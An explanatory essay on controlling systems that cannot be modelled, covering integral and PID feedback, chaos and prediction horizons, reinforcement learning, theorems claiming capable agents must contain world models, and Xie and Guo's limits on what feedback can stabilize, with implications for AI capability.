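# Controlling systems that cannot be modelled, and what it implies for AI capability

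## What it means to control a system without a model

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to act on a system so that it behaves as wanted. Most of the theory starts from a model, which is a set of equations for what the system will do next under each possible action. Yet many working controllers contain no such equations, and some of them stabilize systems that nobody can forecast for long. Engineers and researchers who study the mind have long asked how far control without a model can go. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because people who forecast AI capabilities disagree over whether acting capably on the world requires predicting it.

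### Feedback in a heating controller

A room with an electric heater illustrates the basic terms of control. The *system* is the thing under control, here the air and walls of the room. The *controller*, or *policy*, is the rule that turns observations into actions, here thermometer readings into heater power. The *actuator* is the device through which the controller acts, here the heater. *Feedback* means choosing each action based on what the system has just done. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it gives out the same heat whether the window is open or shut.

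Suppose the target temperature is 20 degrees. Once a minute the controller subtracts the reading from 20, adds the result to a running total, and sets the heater's power in proportion to that total. When the room is at 18 degrees, the total grows by 2 a minute and the power rises. If the room overshoots to 21, the total shrinks by 1 a minute and the power falls. The power stops changing only when the reading is 20. The rule doesn't use the thickness of the walls or the temperature outside. If somebody opens a window, the temperature drops, the total grows again, and the heater ends up at the higher power needed to keep the room at 20 degrees with the window open.

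Engineers call this integral action, and they usually add a term for the present error. With *e* for the error, *u* for the heater's power, and *k* and *kᵢ* for two fixed numbers (the gains), the rule is

u(t) = k·e(t) + kᵢ·∫e(τ)dτ, with the integral running from 0 to t.

In *PID Control*, Åström and Hägglund (2020) prove, without using an equation for the room, that such a controller leaves no lasting error. If everything settled at the wrong temperature, the error would stay at some value other than zero. The integral would then grow by the same amount every minute, and the heater's power would grow with it. That contradicts the assumption that everything had settled, so the lasting error must be zero.

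It does assume that a steady state exists, and ensuring that one does is most of the difficulty. If *kᵢ* is too large, the heater is still running hard when the room reaches 20 degrees, so the room overshoots, and the temperature can oscillate more and more widely. If a cooler is connected in place of the heater, the same rule will make a cold room even colder. So whoever sets the gains has to know which way the actuator pushes and roughly how fast the room responds. They can learn this from an experiment instead of from equations. In a method that Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942, the engineer turns up the gain until the system begins to oscillate, notes the gain and the period of the oscillation, and sets the controller to fixed fractions of them. Another problem arises when the heater is already at full power, because the total keeps growing although the power cannot, and it then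 takes a long time to come down. The usual solution is to calculate how much the actuator can deliver and hold the total near that limit, which requires a small model of the heater but still none of the room.

Controllers of this family run most of the process industry. The full version, PID (proportional, integral, derivative), adds a term for how fast the error is changing, which in effect predicts the error a short time ahead by extending its current trend in a straight line. Åström and Hägglund cite a 2002 survey of over 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 98% of the controllers doing basic regulation used PID feedback. They also report a consultant's experience of paper mills, where half of the loops worked well, a quarter were ineffective and a quarter were dysfunctional, often because of bad tuning or faulty valves. These figures are good evidence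 that simple feedback is cheap and usually adequate for slow, well-behaved processes, but not that it performs as well as a controller with more information about the process would. In many plants, a model-based controller adjusts the targets that the PID controllers hold.

### Explicit and implicit models

The word "model" needs pinning down, because much of the disagreement turns on it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a *world model* as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities

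P(next state = s′ | present state = s, action = a).

A model of the room would give the probability of each temperature a minute from now, for every current temperature and heater setting. The definition deliberately excludes internal records of the current state, such as a thermometer reading, because they predict nothing by themselves.

A model is *explicit* when it is a separate component of the controller that predicts what the system will do under a given action. It is *implicit* when nobody built it in but someone could still recover predictive information from the controller's behaviour or internal states. The heating controller has no explicit model, but it is less clear whether it has an implicit one. Once the room has settled, the running total corresponds to the power needed to hold 20 degrees against that day's heat loss, so an observer could read the total and predict that the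 temperature will hold steady if the heater stays at that setting. But the total only predicts the result of one action in one state, and doesn't show what would happen at half the power. Implicit models come in degrees, and a controller can contain a very limited one.

### Four meanings of "cannot model"

People mean quite different things when they say that a system cannot be modelled. Sometimes they mean that *the rules are known but the path is unpredictable*. Weather is the standard example. Meteorologists have the equations for the motion of air, and their forecasts are good for a few days. After about ten days, the simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place (Heninger and Johnson, 2023, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*).

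In other cases *the equations are unknown*. Biologists can draw a curve relating the number of spawning fish to the number of young that survive, but the curve summarises past observations, which scatter widely around it, and the count of fish in the sea is itself an estimate. The equations for an economy are also unknown, and people change their behaviour when they learn what the central bank or the treasury intends, so a relation that held under one policy may fail under the next. Economists have plenty of models but lack a set of agreed laws like those meteorologists have.

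The main problem with modelling a fusion plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms, is instead that *no simulator* (a program that imitates the system) *is accurate enough*. Physicists know the laws that govern charged particles in magnetic fields, but following the turbulence at every scale would take far too much computing, and every simplification leaves something out. Whether a simulator is good enough depends on which feature of the plasma one wants to control. Simulators compute its overall shape and position well, but they are much worse on turbulence and on the sudden events in which the machine stops confining the plasma.

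Finally, *a model may exist but the controller does not consult it while running*. Any heating engineer could write down the thermal equations of the heated room, but its controller runs without them. So does a neural network that engineers train on a simulator and then install without it, as they have done to control the shape of fusion plasmas. Such a controller may show that nobody needs to solve the equations while acting, but it cannot show that control is possible when nobody has the equations. Arguments about control without models often treat the second claim as if it followed from the first.

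### Chaos and the growth of error

The weather is unpredictable because it is *chaotic*. Chaos is motion that follows fixed rules, with no element of chance, but in which small differences grow exponentially until long-range prediction fails. A toy example has a single rule, which is to double a number between 0 and 1 and drop any whole part. If we apply this rule repeatedly to 0.3 and 0.300001, the gap between the two numbers doubles at each step. After ten steps the gap is about a thousandth. After nineteen it is about 0.52, more than half the range, and knowing one number no longer helps predict the other.

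An error that doubles at each step grows by a factor of about a million in 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so an error of one millionth becomes an error of about one. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely, to one billionth, adds about 10 steps before the error reaches that size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 10.

The *Lyapunov exponent*, usually written λ, is the rate of this growth: while errors are small, a starting error ε₀ becomes roughly ε₀·e^(λn) after n steps. For doubling, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. The *prediction horizon*, meaning how far ahead one can forecast to a stated accuracy Δ, is then

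n = ln(Δ/ε₀) / λ.

Heninger and Johnson note that reducing the initial uncertainty extends how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted only logarithmically. They argue from this that there are limits to what even a superintelligence could predict. But in relatively simple chaotic systems, the long-run statistics remain predictable even when the path is not, much as climate can be predictable when weather is not. In harder cases, the statistics also drift unpredictably or depend on where the system started.

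The twenty-step horizon applies only to forecasts that are made once and never updated. A controller that measures the system again at every step gives the error only one step to grow. If each measurement is accurate to one millionth and the actuator can cancel the deviation at once, the error reaches only two millionths before it is corrected. Control then depends on whether the measurements come often enough for the given λ, and whether the actuator is strong and fast enough and pushes in the right direction.

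### Ways of learning a controller

A person wrote the heating rule. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) instead finds a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, such as a score that falls with each degree of error and each unit of electricity used. In *model-free RL*, the algorithm tries settings and shifts the policy towards those that led to higher scores, without learning to predict the temperature. In *model-based RL*, the algorithm learns a predictive model, or is given one by its designers, and uses it to plan ahead or to generate simulated experience to train on. Researchers often report results as *regret*, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable in the same environment.

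*Offline RL* learns from a fixed record of past operation, such as last winter's log of temperatures and heater settings, with no new trials. It can be model-free or model-based. Its weakness is that the log can't show the effect of settings nobody tried, such as running the heater at full power. *Adaptive control* is an older engineering tradition in which the controller estimates unknown features of the system, such as the rate of heat loss, and adjusts itself while it runs. The designer commonly supplies the form of the equations, and the controller estimates the numbers in them. The border between adaptive and ordinary control is not sharp. Åström and Hägglund remark that engineers sometimes call plain integral action adaptive, since it adjusts to changing disturbances.

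The label "model-free" often causes confusion because it describes the learning algorithm, not where its experience came from. Trial and error can take millions of attempts, which nobody would allow on a real fusion machine, so engineers usually run the trials in a simulator, which computes each outcome from equations that somebody wrote down. A model-free algorithm trained this way still depends on a model, as a planner does, but during training rather than when choosing actions. This dependence leads to the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a controller is moved to the real system and the simulator was wrong about something that matters.

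### Two old positions

The disagreement over whether control needs a model is older than any of these algorithms. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued from a theorem that the best and simplest regulator has to be a model of what it regulates, and concluded that a brain must model its surroundings. They called regulation by error, the method used by the controller in the heated room, "primitive and demonstrably inferior". In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled, whereas nerves in the skin react to a stream of icy air directly, so the body warms before the blood temperature drops. The criticism is fair, and it is consistent with the proof about integral action, which removes the lasting error but does not prevent the chill just after somebody opens the window.

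Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the other side. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without learned representations of the world. He had practical reasons. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a vehicle that was to follow a paved road by camera. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but they failed because the images did not yield accurate models. Two teams then dropped the three-dimensional model and succeeded by picking out the patch of road in the picture and steering to stay on it. Brooks's robots did keep internal states, and a historical review that borrows his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes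 him objecting that critics took him to be against all representation. It is less clear how far the road example generalises, because a road-following vehicle has everything it needs in front of the camera, while a driver choosing between two roads to a town beyond the horizon cannot see where they lead.

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder illustrated this way of thinking with the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms tipped with metal balls. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage narrows the steam valve. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Governors were in use long before James Clerk Maxwell published his mathematical analysis of them in 1868. Van Gelder argued in 1995 that the device regulates speed without representing anything, and that cognition might work in the same way.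 William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms does stand in for the speed of the flywheel, and that the valve opens and closes correctly only because it does. Bechtel seems right, but the governor still has no world model, because the angle corresponds to the engine's current speed and nothing in the mechanism corresponds to what the speed would be a second later if the valve were set differently.

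## Theorems that say a capable agent must contain a model

Watt's governor regulates an engine without containing a world model, so not every controller needs one. A model might still be unavoidable at some level of skill or for some range of tasks. Several theorems conclude that it is, but their definitions of a model differ greatly, and what each one proves depends heavily on its definition.

### The good regulator theorem

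Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three sets of events: S in the system, R in the regulator, and Z for the outcomes. A fixed rule gives the outcome of every pair, z = ψ(r, s). In their example a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. S covers the flight of the bird and the mechanics of the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. They call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy:

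H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z).

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes responds to state s with r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to z₂. Suppose also that s occurs 20% of the time, that the regulator uses the two responses equally often, and that over all states z₁ occurs 60% of the time and z₂ 40%. If the regulator always responded to s with r₁, the shares would become 70% and 30%, and the entropy of the outcomes would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.88. So the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a state only among responses that lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to a given state. Its response is then a function of the system's state, r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby count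 any regulator of this form as a model of the system.

This result is much weaker than the title of their paper suggests. The proof assumes that the regulator sees s itself, so it never has to work out the state of the system from partial evidence. The proof also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby concede that others may do equally well without being models, though they dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". If one response is best in every state, the function h can be constant, and a regulator that always gives that response counts as a "model" of the system, however complicated the system is. Low entropy also doesn't mean success in the ordinary sense. If a broken heater leaves the room at 5 degrees every day, the entropy of the outcome is zero. The proof does show that a regulator with a full view of the system gains nothing by acting at random, but h does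 not predict anything.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth published a repair in 2021, in which the regulator gets its information in two parts and can keep only a summary of the first. For example, a ship's navigator takes sightings, writes a note, discards the sightings, and later receives an order to sail to some port. The note only needs to give a course if the order always names the same port, but it has to record where the ship probably is if the order may name any of a hundred ports. Wentworth assumes that whenever two sets of sightings imply different probabilities for the ship's position, the best course differs for at least one possible order. Under this condition, the shortest note that always allows the best choice is equivalent to the full probability distribution over positions, given the sightings.

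The "model" has real content here because the regulator may face a variety of tasks. The result still assumes that the regulator plays perfectly and that its note contains nothing superfluous. A distribution over the ship's present position describes only the current state. It isn't a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, because it doesn't give the effect of turning the wheel. It would become one only if the unknown "state" included how the ship responds.

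### Why a constant disturbance requires an integrator

Control theorists have a narrower theorem, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved in 1976 for linear systems, where effects add up and scale in proportion. The simplest case is the heated room. Let x be the room's deviation from its target in degrees, u the warming from the heater, and d a constant disturbance, and suppose that

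x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t) + d.

A draught takes away one degree a minute, so d = −1. If the controller reacts only to the present error, with u = −0.4·x, the room settles where x = 0.9x − 0.4x − 1. This gives x = −2, so the room stays two degrees too cold. Raising the gain from 0.4 to 0.9 halves the error to one degree but doesn't remove it.

To hold x at zero, the heater must supply exactly one degree a minute. Against a stronger draught it might need to supply three. The controller's only input, the error, is zero in both cases, yet its output must differ for as long as the draught lasts. It must therefore store a number that stays constant while the error is zero and changes when it isn't. This store is an integrator, the running total in the heating controller. The proof about integral action showed that an integrator is enough to remove a lasting error, and this argument shows that one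 is also necessary to do so for every constant draught.

The principle gets its name because the store copies the rule that the disturbance follows. A constant disturbance obeys d(t+1) = d(t), and so does the stored number when there is no error. The controller would need an internal oscillator with a period of one day to reject a disturbance that rises and falls daily. So perfect rejection requires a model, but only of the disturbance. The controller has no copy of the 0.9, which describes the room. A controller that is allowed to leave a small error doesn't need the integrator either.

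### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Extending such results beyond their original settings usually requires strong assumptions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, avoid these assumptions by redefining what it means to have a model. They consider an agent with internal states x, an environment with states y, and a set G of acceptable combinations of the two. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once their combined state is in it.

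An observer can then interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with x in R. For example, if a thermostat's switch is on in normal running only while the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief and the reading allow. The new belief may also include other states, which they interpret as forgetting.

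They give a doorstop as an example of how little this can amount to. It has one internal state, so the observer credits it with one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere in R. The theorem also covers a detective who eliminates suspects and whose beliefs depend on the evidence in a complicated way.

This sense of "model" doesn't limit how a controller can be built. The theorem is an equivalence, and Virgo and colleagues describe the belief map as the regulating set "in disguise". Anything that regulates satisfies the theorem, so nobody could use it to argue that a controller without predictive machinery must fail. It suggests asking instead how much the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's internal state. They vary a great deal for the detective and not at all for the doorstop, but the paper has no measure of this variation.

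### Extracting a model from a general agent

The theorem of Richens and colleagues has more content because their kind of model can be wrong, and an observer can check its probabilities against the true ones. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. The agent sees the current state exactly.

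Each goal combines simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of such conditions, and a composite goal is met by completing any one of several lists. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and then the living room, or the living room and then the kitchen, before returning to its charger. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest list, so the robot's goal has depth three. The agent can take any goal up to depth n with a maximum failure rate δ, which means that its chance of success on each goal is at least (1−δ) times the best achievable. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

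An outsider who doesn't know the probabilities can find them by giving the agent goals and watching its first move. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The outsider sets an either-or goal in which the agent tries a in s ten times. If the agent first moves "left", it succeeds when at most k of the ten attempts lead to s′. If it first moves "right", it succeeds when more than k do.

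Suppose P is 0.3. The chance of at most two successes in ten is 38%, so the agent should go right for k = 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it should go left for k = 3. The outsider sees the switch at 3 and estimates P as 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because the worse branch offers far less than 90% of the better one's chance at both k = 2 and k = 3. An agent with δ = 0.4 could already go left at k = 2, because the left branch's 38% chance is just over 60% of the right branch's 62%. The outsider might then estimate P as 0.2.

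For a perfect agent the switch comes at the median number of successes. For an imperfect one, the failure rate guarantees that the chance of at most k successes and the chance of at least k successes, at the switching point, are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), which is 0.47 when δ is 0.1. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then puts the switching point within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the mean. Each attempt adds two conditions to the goal and the first move adds one, so N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. The error of the estimate P̂ is therefore at most

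|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. This is the usual statistical error from counting N coin tosses, slightly widened because the agent is imperfect. The bound depends far more on depth than on the failure rate. If the agent succeeded only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound at depth 50 would rise from 0.11 to 0.14.

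The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 50 is 0.02, so the estimate could be zero. An agent could therefore meet the requirement without distinguishing a one-in-a-hundred accident from an impossible one. At depth 500 the bound shrinks to 0.007.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The extraction program had access only to the agents' choices.

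With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.034 for depth 50, and it levelled off at 0.031 by depth 200. With 500 steps, it stayed near 0.16 however deep the goals were, presumably because the agents had learned the environment badly. Every agent also failed completely on some goals. That breaks the theorem's assumption about the failure rate, yet the procedure worked as long as the average failure was low. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved that a low average is enough, even for agents that choose partly at random. In the resulting error bound, one part shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and another stays about as large as the average regret.

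The experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear, because each agent was designed to estimate the transition probabilities from its exploration and plan with them. The test confirms that the procedure can recover a built-in model from behaviour alone. It doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one. Researchers investigate that question by inspecting trained networks.

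### Agents with one goal or a short horizon

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal without any world model if all its goals have to come true immediately after its first action. Suppose button A lights a lamp 90% of the time and button B 80% of the time. An agent that wants the lamp lit should press A, and one that wants it dark should press B. These choices would be the same if the probabilities were 20% and 10%. The agent only needs to know which button is more likely to light the lamp, so an observer cannot infer the probabilities from its behaviour. In the extreme case where both buttons have the same effect, any choice is optimal and the shared probability could be anything from zero to one.

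Many controllers lie between this agent and the general one, because they pursue a single goal over a long time. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much such a policy reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. They assume an observer who at first considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal for some reward that depends on the state gives this observer exactly n·log₂ m bits of information about the environment, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions.

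In the proof, swapping the labels of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. By this symmetry, each of the mⁿ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of the environments, so learning which one is optimal cuts the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

Describing an environment of this size takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits is a very partial description. It is also exactly the space needed to write down one of five actions for each of 20 states, so the result doesn't show that the policy contains any knowledge beyond its own list of actions. Only someone who already knows that the policy is optimal can get this information from it. If "always take action one" is optimal, it yields the same 46 bits as any other optimal policy, even though a very simple device could follow it. The calculation supports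 the view that success at one task requires some fit to the environment, but that fit can fall far short of a model that would help with a second task.

### What the test goals demand

The theorem of Richens and colleagues depends heavily on the agent being general, so it matters which goals the agent has to be good at. Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals "feels unnatural", and that success at these goals amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The objection has some merit, because an agent that always makes the right bet about how often an action will work does, in effect, know how often it works.

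In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) sharpens the point. Only the agent's first move requires skill. After that, it can act at random and still succeed as often as the best policy, because the goals set no time limit and it will eventually return to the right state and try the right action often enough.

That first choice is also the only one that feedback can't improve. The heating controller succeeds because it can act, see the result and correct itself. In the either-or goals, the agent must choose a branch before it has observed anything, and it can't switch later. The proof therefore shows that an agent needs a model to choose well between commitments it can't revise. A controller that corrects a small deviation every millisecond mostly doesn't face such choices, unlike a driver picking one of two roads to a distant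 town.

Richens and colleagues defend the theorem by stressing that its proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work too. Cifuentes supports them by showing that goals with just two alternatives are enough. One such goal is to choose between one success and a run of failures. If the chance of success, P, is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row, with a chance of 34%, to one success. But it prefers one success to four failures in a row, which have a chance of 24%. Those two choices alone place P between 0.28 and 0.32. Anyone who decides whether to rely on an unreliable machine is making a bet of this kind. The use of such goals is not a good reason to dismiss the theorem as circular, but its conclusion covers only what the goals test.

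### Knowing the next step without forecasting the path

The theorem requires a model that covers only one step at a time, so it does not rule out capable action on unpredictable systems. For example, under the doubling rule, divide the range from 0 to 1 into quarters, and suppose the agent sees only which quarter the number is in. If the number is equally likely to be anywhere in the first quarter, doubling takes it to the first or second quarter with probability one half each. A table of these probabilities is a perfect world model for this system. But after two steps the number is equally likely to be in any quarter, and the model forecasts no better than a blind guess. A general agent in a chaotic environment would therefore need accurate short-term probabilities, but it could have them without being able to predict where the system will be next week.

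The other assumptions restrict the theorem more. The probabilities must stay fixed, which they don't in an economy where people respond to policy. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes cases where it can wreck the machine or fish a stock to extinction. The theorem doesn't cover the heating controller because the controller can be given a new target temperature but no other kind of goal.

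Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's choices. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the outsider would need several queries for each. The agent might plan with a compact internal model or produce the same choices in some other way. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how the agent uses the information, but they still infer that the difficulty of learning accurate models limits how general an AI system can become.

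### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Nobody observes the full state of a plasma or a fish stock, so assuming full observation is a serious limitation in the harder cases of control. Three papers from 2026 relax this assumption in different ways.

Nayebi shows that a competent agent then needs memory. For example, a thermometer might read 18 degrees twice, once while the room is warming and once while it is cooling. The agent has to bet on whether the reading will be higher in a minute if the heater stays as it is, and the chance of that is, say, 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. An agent that remembers only the current reading must treat the two cases alike, so on average it wins half its bets, while the best possible agent wins 90%. Its regret is 44%, because it wins 44% fewer bets than the best possible agent. To do better, it has to remember something that distinguishes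 the two cases, such as the previous reading.

Such bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent would make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it must put the event's probability between 70% and 80%. Low average regret over many such choices guarantees that an outsider can recover the agent's predictions with a small average error. These are predictions of future observations under given actions, and the hidden state may remain unknown. Nayebi also makes explicit that the result depends on the tasks, because an agent need not distinguish anything that its goals don't test.

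Cifuentes keeps the original goals, which refer to the true states of the environment, and proves that the theorem still holds when the agent sees only partial observations or acts partly at random. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move gets at least half the best possible success on every either-or goal, yet its choices carry no information about the environment. Under partial observation, the paper acknowledges, the agent may achieve a goal without ever being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, the result can fail. In an environment where every state produces the same observation, no goal about observations depends on the hidden probabilities, so an optimal agent need not model them.

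Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that someone can restart the environment, recreate the same history and probe the agent repeatedly. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a system whose state the agent sees only in part.) Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. The recreated history can be approximate. Accepting histories that leave the agent with roughly the right beliefs adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. The assumption holds for simulators and nearly holds for some laboratory experiments, but it fails for systems such as an economy, which nobody can restart.

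### Agents that must cope with a changed environment

All these results concern new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in the environment must have learned a causal model, meaning one that includes which variables drive which. This is a stronger requirement. When the temperature and pressure of a machine's coolant always rise and fall together, an agent can plan from a table of what follows each action, without knowing whether the temperature drives the pressure or the other way round. If a mechanic then fits a valve that holds the pressure constant, the agent needs to know whether the temperature will still rise, and the table doesn't contain the answer.

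These proofs also cannot establish that an agent knows what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. Nayebi shows that even perfect transition probabilities do not, in general, settle this. Suppose that each of two treatments cures half of all patients. The figures are the same whether the treatments cure the same half or opposite halves. Someone who knows only the figures can choose a treatment for the next patient as well as anyone could, but cannot say whether a patient who died under the first would have lived under the second.

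## Theorems on how much ignorance feedback can overcome

The theorems about general agents assume capable behaviour and derive what the agent must contain. Control theorists instead assume that a controller starts with almost no information about how the system responds, and ask whether any feedback rule could keep the system within bounds.

### One unknown function

In the basic setting the state is a single number. If y(t) is the state at step t, u(t) the controller's input and w(t) a disturbance, then

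y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked when one feedback rule could keep an unknown system bounded forever from any starting point. A function f determines where the system would go next if nobody acted on it. The controller measures the state exactly, and its input adds directly to the next state, but it has no formula for f and no record of past behaviour. A disturbance can take any values within some limit, and the controller doesn't have that limit either.

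Their answer depends on how steep f is. They measure this by L, which is roughly the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| + c

holds for every pair of states x and y, with some constant c. The constant allows f to jump about by a limited amount, so L reflects only the slope over long distances. The function f(y) = 2y has L = 2, while any function that stays between two fixed values has L = 0, however ragged it is.

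Xie and Guo proved that a single rule stabilizes every system with L below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91). At or above that value, no rule can stabilize them all, even with unlimited memory and computing power, because for each rule some function in the class makes the state unbounded. This function stays fixed while the controller runs, but it is a worst case for that rule, and a different rule might handle it easily.

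### The nearest-neighbour rule

The controller that achieves this limit keeps a list of past responses. After each step, it subtracts its own input from the new state, which leaves the value of f at the previous state plus the disturbance. It stores this response with the previous state. To choose the next input, it finds the earlier state nearest to the present one and uses the response stored with it as an estimate of the present response. The input is a target minus this estimate.

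If that earlier state is within a fixed distance of the current one, the target is wherever the engineer wants the system to go. If it is farther away, the estimate may be poor, so the target is the midpoint between the lowest and highest states so far. Xie and Guo choose the midpoint because the next estimate will be accurate only if the next state is close to states already on the list.

For example, suppose f(y) = 2y, there is no disturbance, and the system starts at 1 with a first input of 0 and a threshold of 0.05.

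| Step | State | Nearest earlier state | Stored response | Midpoint | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.125 | −3.875 |
| 4 | 6.625 | 5.25 | 10.5 | 3.8125 | −6.6875 |
| 5 | 6.5625 | 6.625 | 13.25 | 3.8125 | −9.4375 |
| 6 | 3.6875 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.8125 | −3.1875 |

The state climbs for four steps while the controller collects data, but only to 6.625. Without control it would have reached 16. It then falls, and on the thirteenth step it returns to exactly 3.6875. The list already has an entry for that value, so the controller can start steering. If the engineer wants the state at 4, it goes to 4, slips to 3.4375, then returns to 4 and stays there.

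### Where the limit comes from

Leaving aside the constant c and the disturbance, the estimate is wrong by at most L times the distance to the nearest earlier state. In the worst case every new state lands beyond the end of the range visited so far. The nearest earlier state is then the old end of the range, and its distance is the amount by which the range has just widened. If R(t) is the width of the range, the next state can land as far as L·(R(t) − R(t−1)) from the midpoint, so that

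R(t+1) = R(t)/2 + L·(R(t) − R(t−1)).

With L = 2, the widths in the example are 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 5.625. The formula gives 5.5625 for the next width, which is less than the width already reached. The range of visited states can't shrink, so the new state must lie inside it, close to states on the list. The same rule fails with f(y) = 3y. The states are 1, 3, 8, 19.5, 44.75 and 98.625, and they keep growing because each step widens the range by more than the list of responses can correct for.

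For steep functions, the behaviour changes from one kind to the other when L becomes large enough for the equation z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0 to have real solutions. This happens when (L + ½)² = 4L, which gives L = 3/2 + √2. Xie and Guo use a recurrence of this type to explain their constant. Aiming away from the midpoint wouldn't help, because a worst-case function could then push the state further out on the other side.

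The controller fails on f(y) = 3y only because of what it doesn't know at the start. If it had known that f was a straight line through zero, one undisturbed observation would have given it the slope, and it could have cancelled the response exactly from then on. Xie and Guo show that even knowing only a symmetry of the function, so that the response at y also gives the response at −y, raises the limit.

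### Whether the list is a model

The nearest-neighbour controller starts without a model but soon acquires one. For any state close to an entry on its list, it can predict the next state under any input, including inputs it has never tried, by adding the input to the stored response. This fits Richens and colleagues' definition of a world model, at least near the states already visited. The model is explicit, because the rule computes the prediction as a separate step. The prediction's possible error grows with the distance from the nearest entry.

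So the theorem shows that a controller can work without a model supplied in advance, but not that it can work without any model. A fixed rule, u = −2y, would hold the system in the example with no list and no prediction, but someone would have to know in advance that 2 was the right number to use. The theorem also relies on an important assumption, that the controller knows an input of 1 moves the next state by exactly 1.

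The model can be quite crude. Xie and Guo note that an engineer could divide the range of states into small intervals and keep only one entry for each. This would add a bounded error to the estimates, and the rule tolerates bounded errors. The rule also requires forecasts of only one step ahead.

### A known curve with one unknown number

More prior knowledge allows much faster growth, though still within a limit. Suppose the controller has the shape of the response but not its size, so that

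y(t+1) = θ·y(t)^b + u(t) + w(t+1),

where the power b is known and the multiplier θ is not. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys this case. If b is below 4, the controller can estimate θ by least squares, cancel the estimated response and keep the system stable. If b is 4 or more, every feedback rule fails with positive probability, and the state then grows faster than exponentially.

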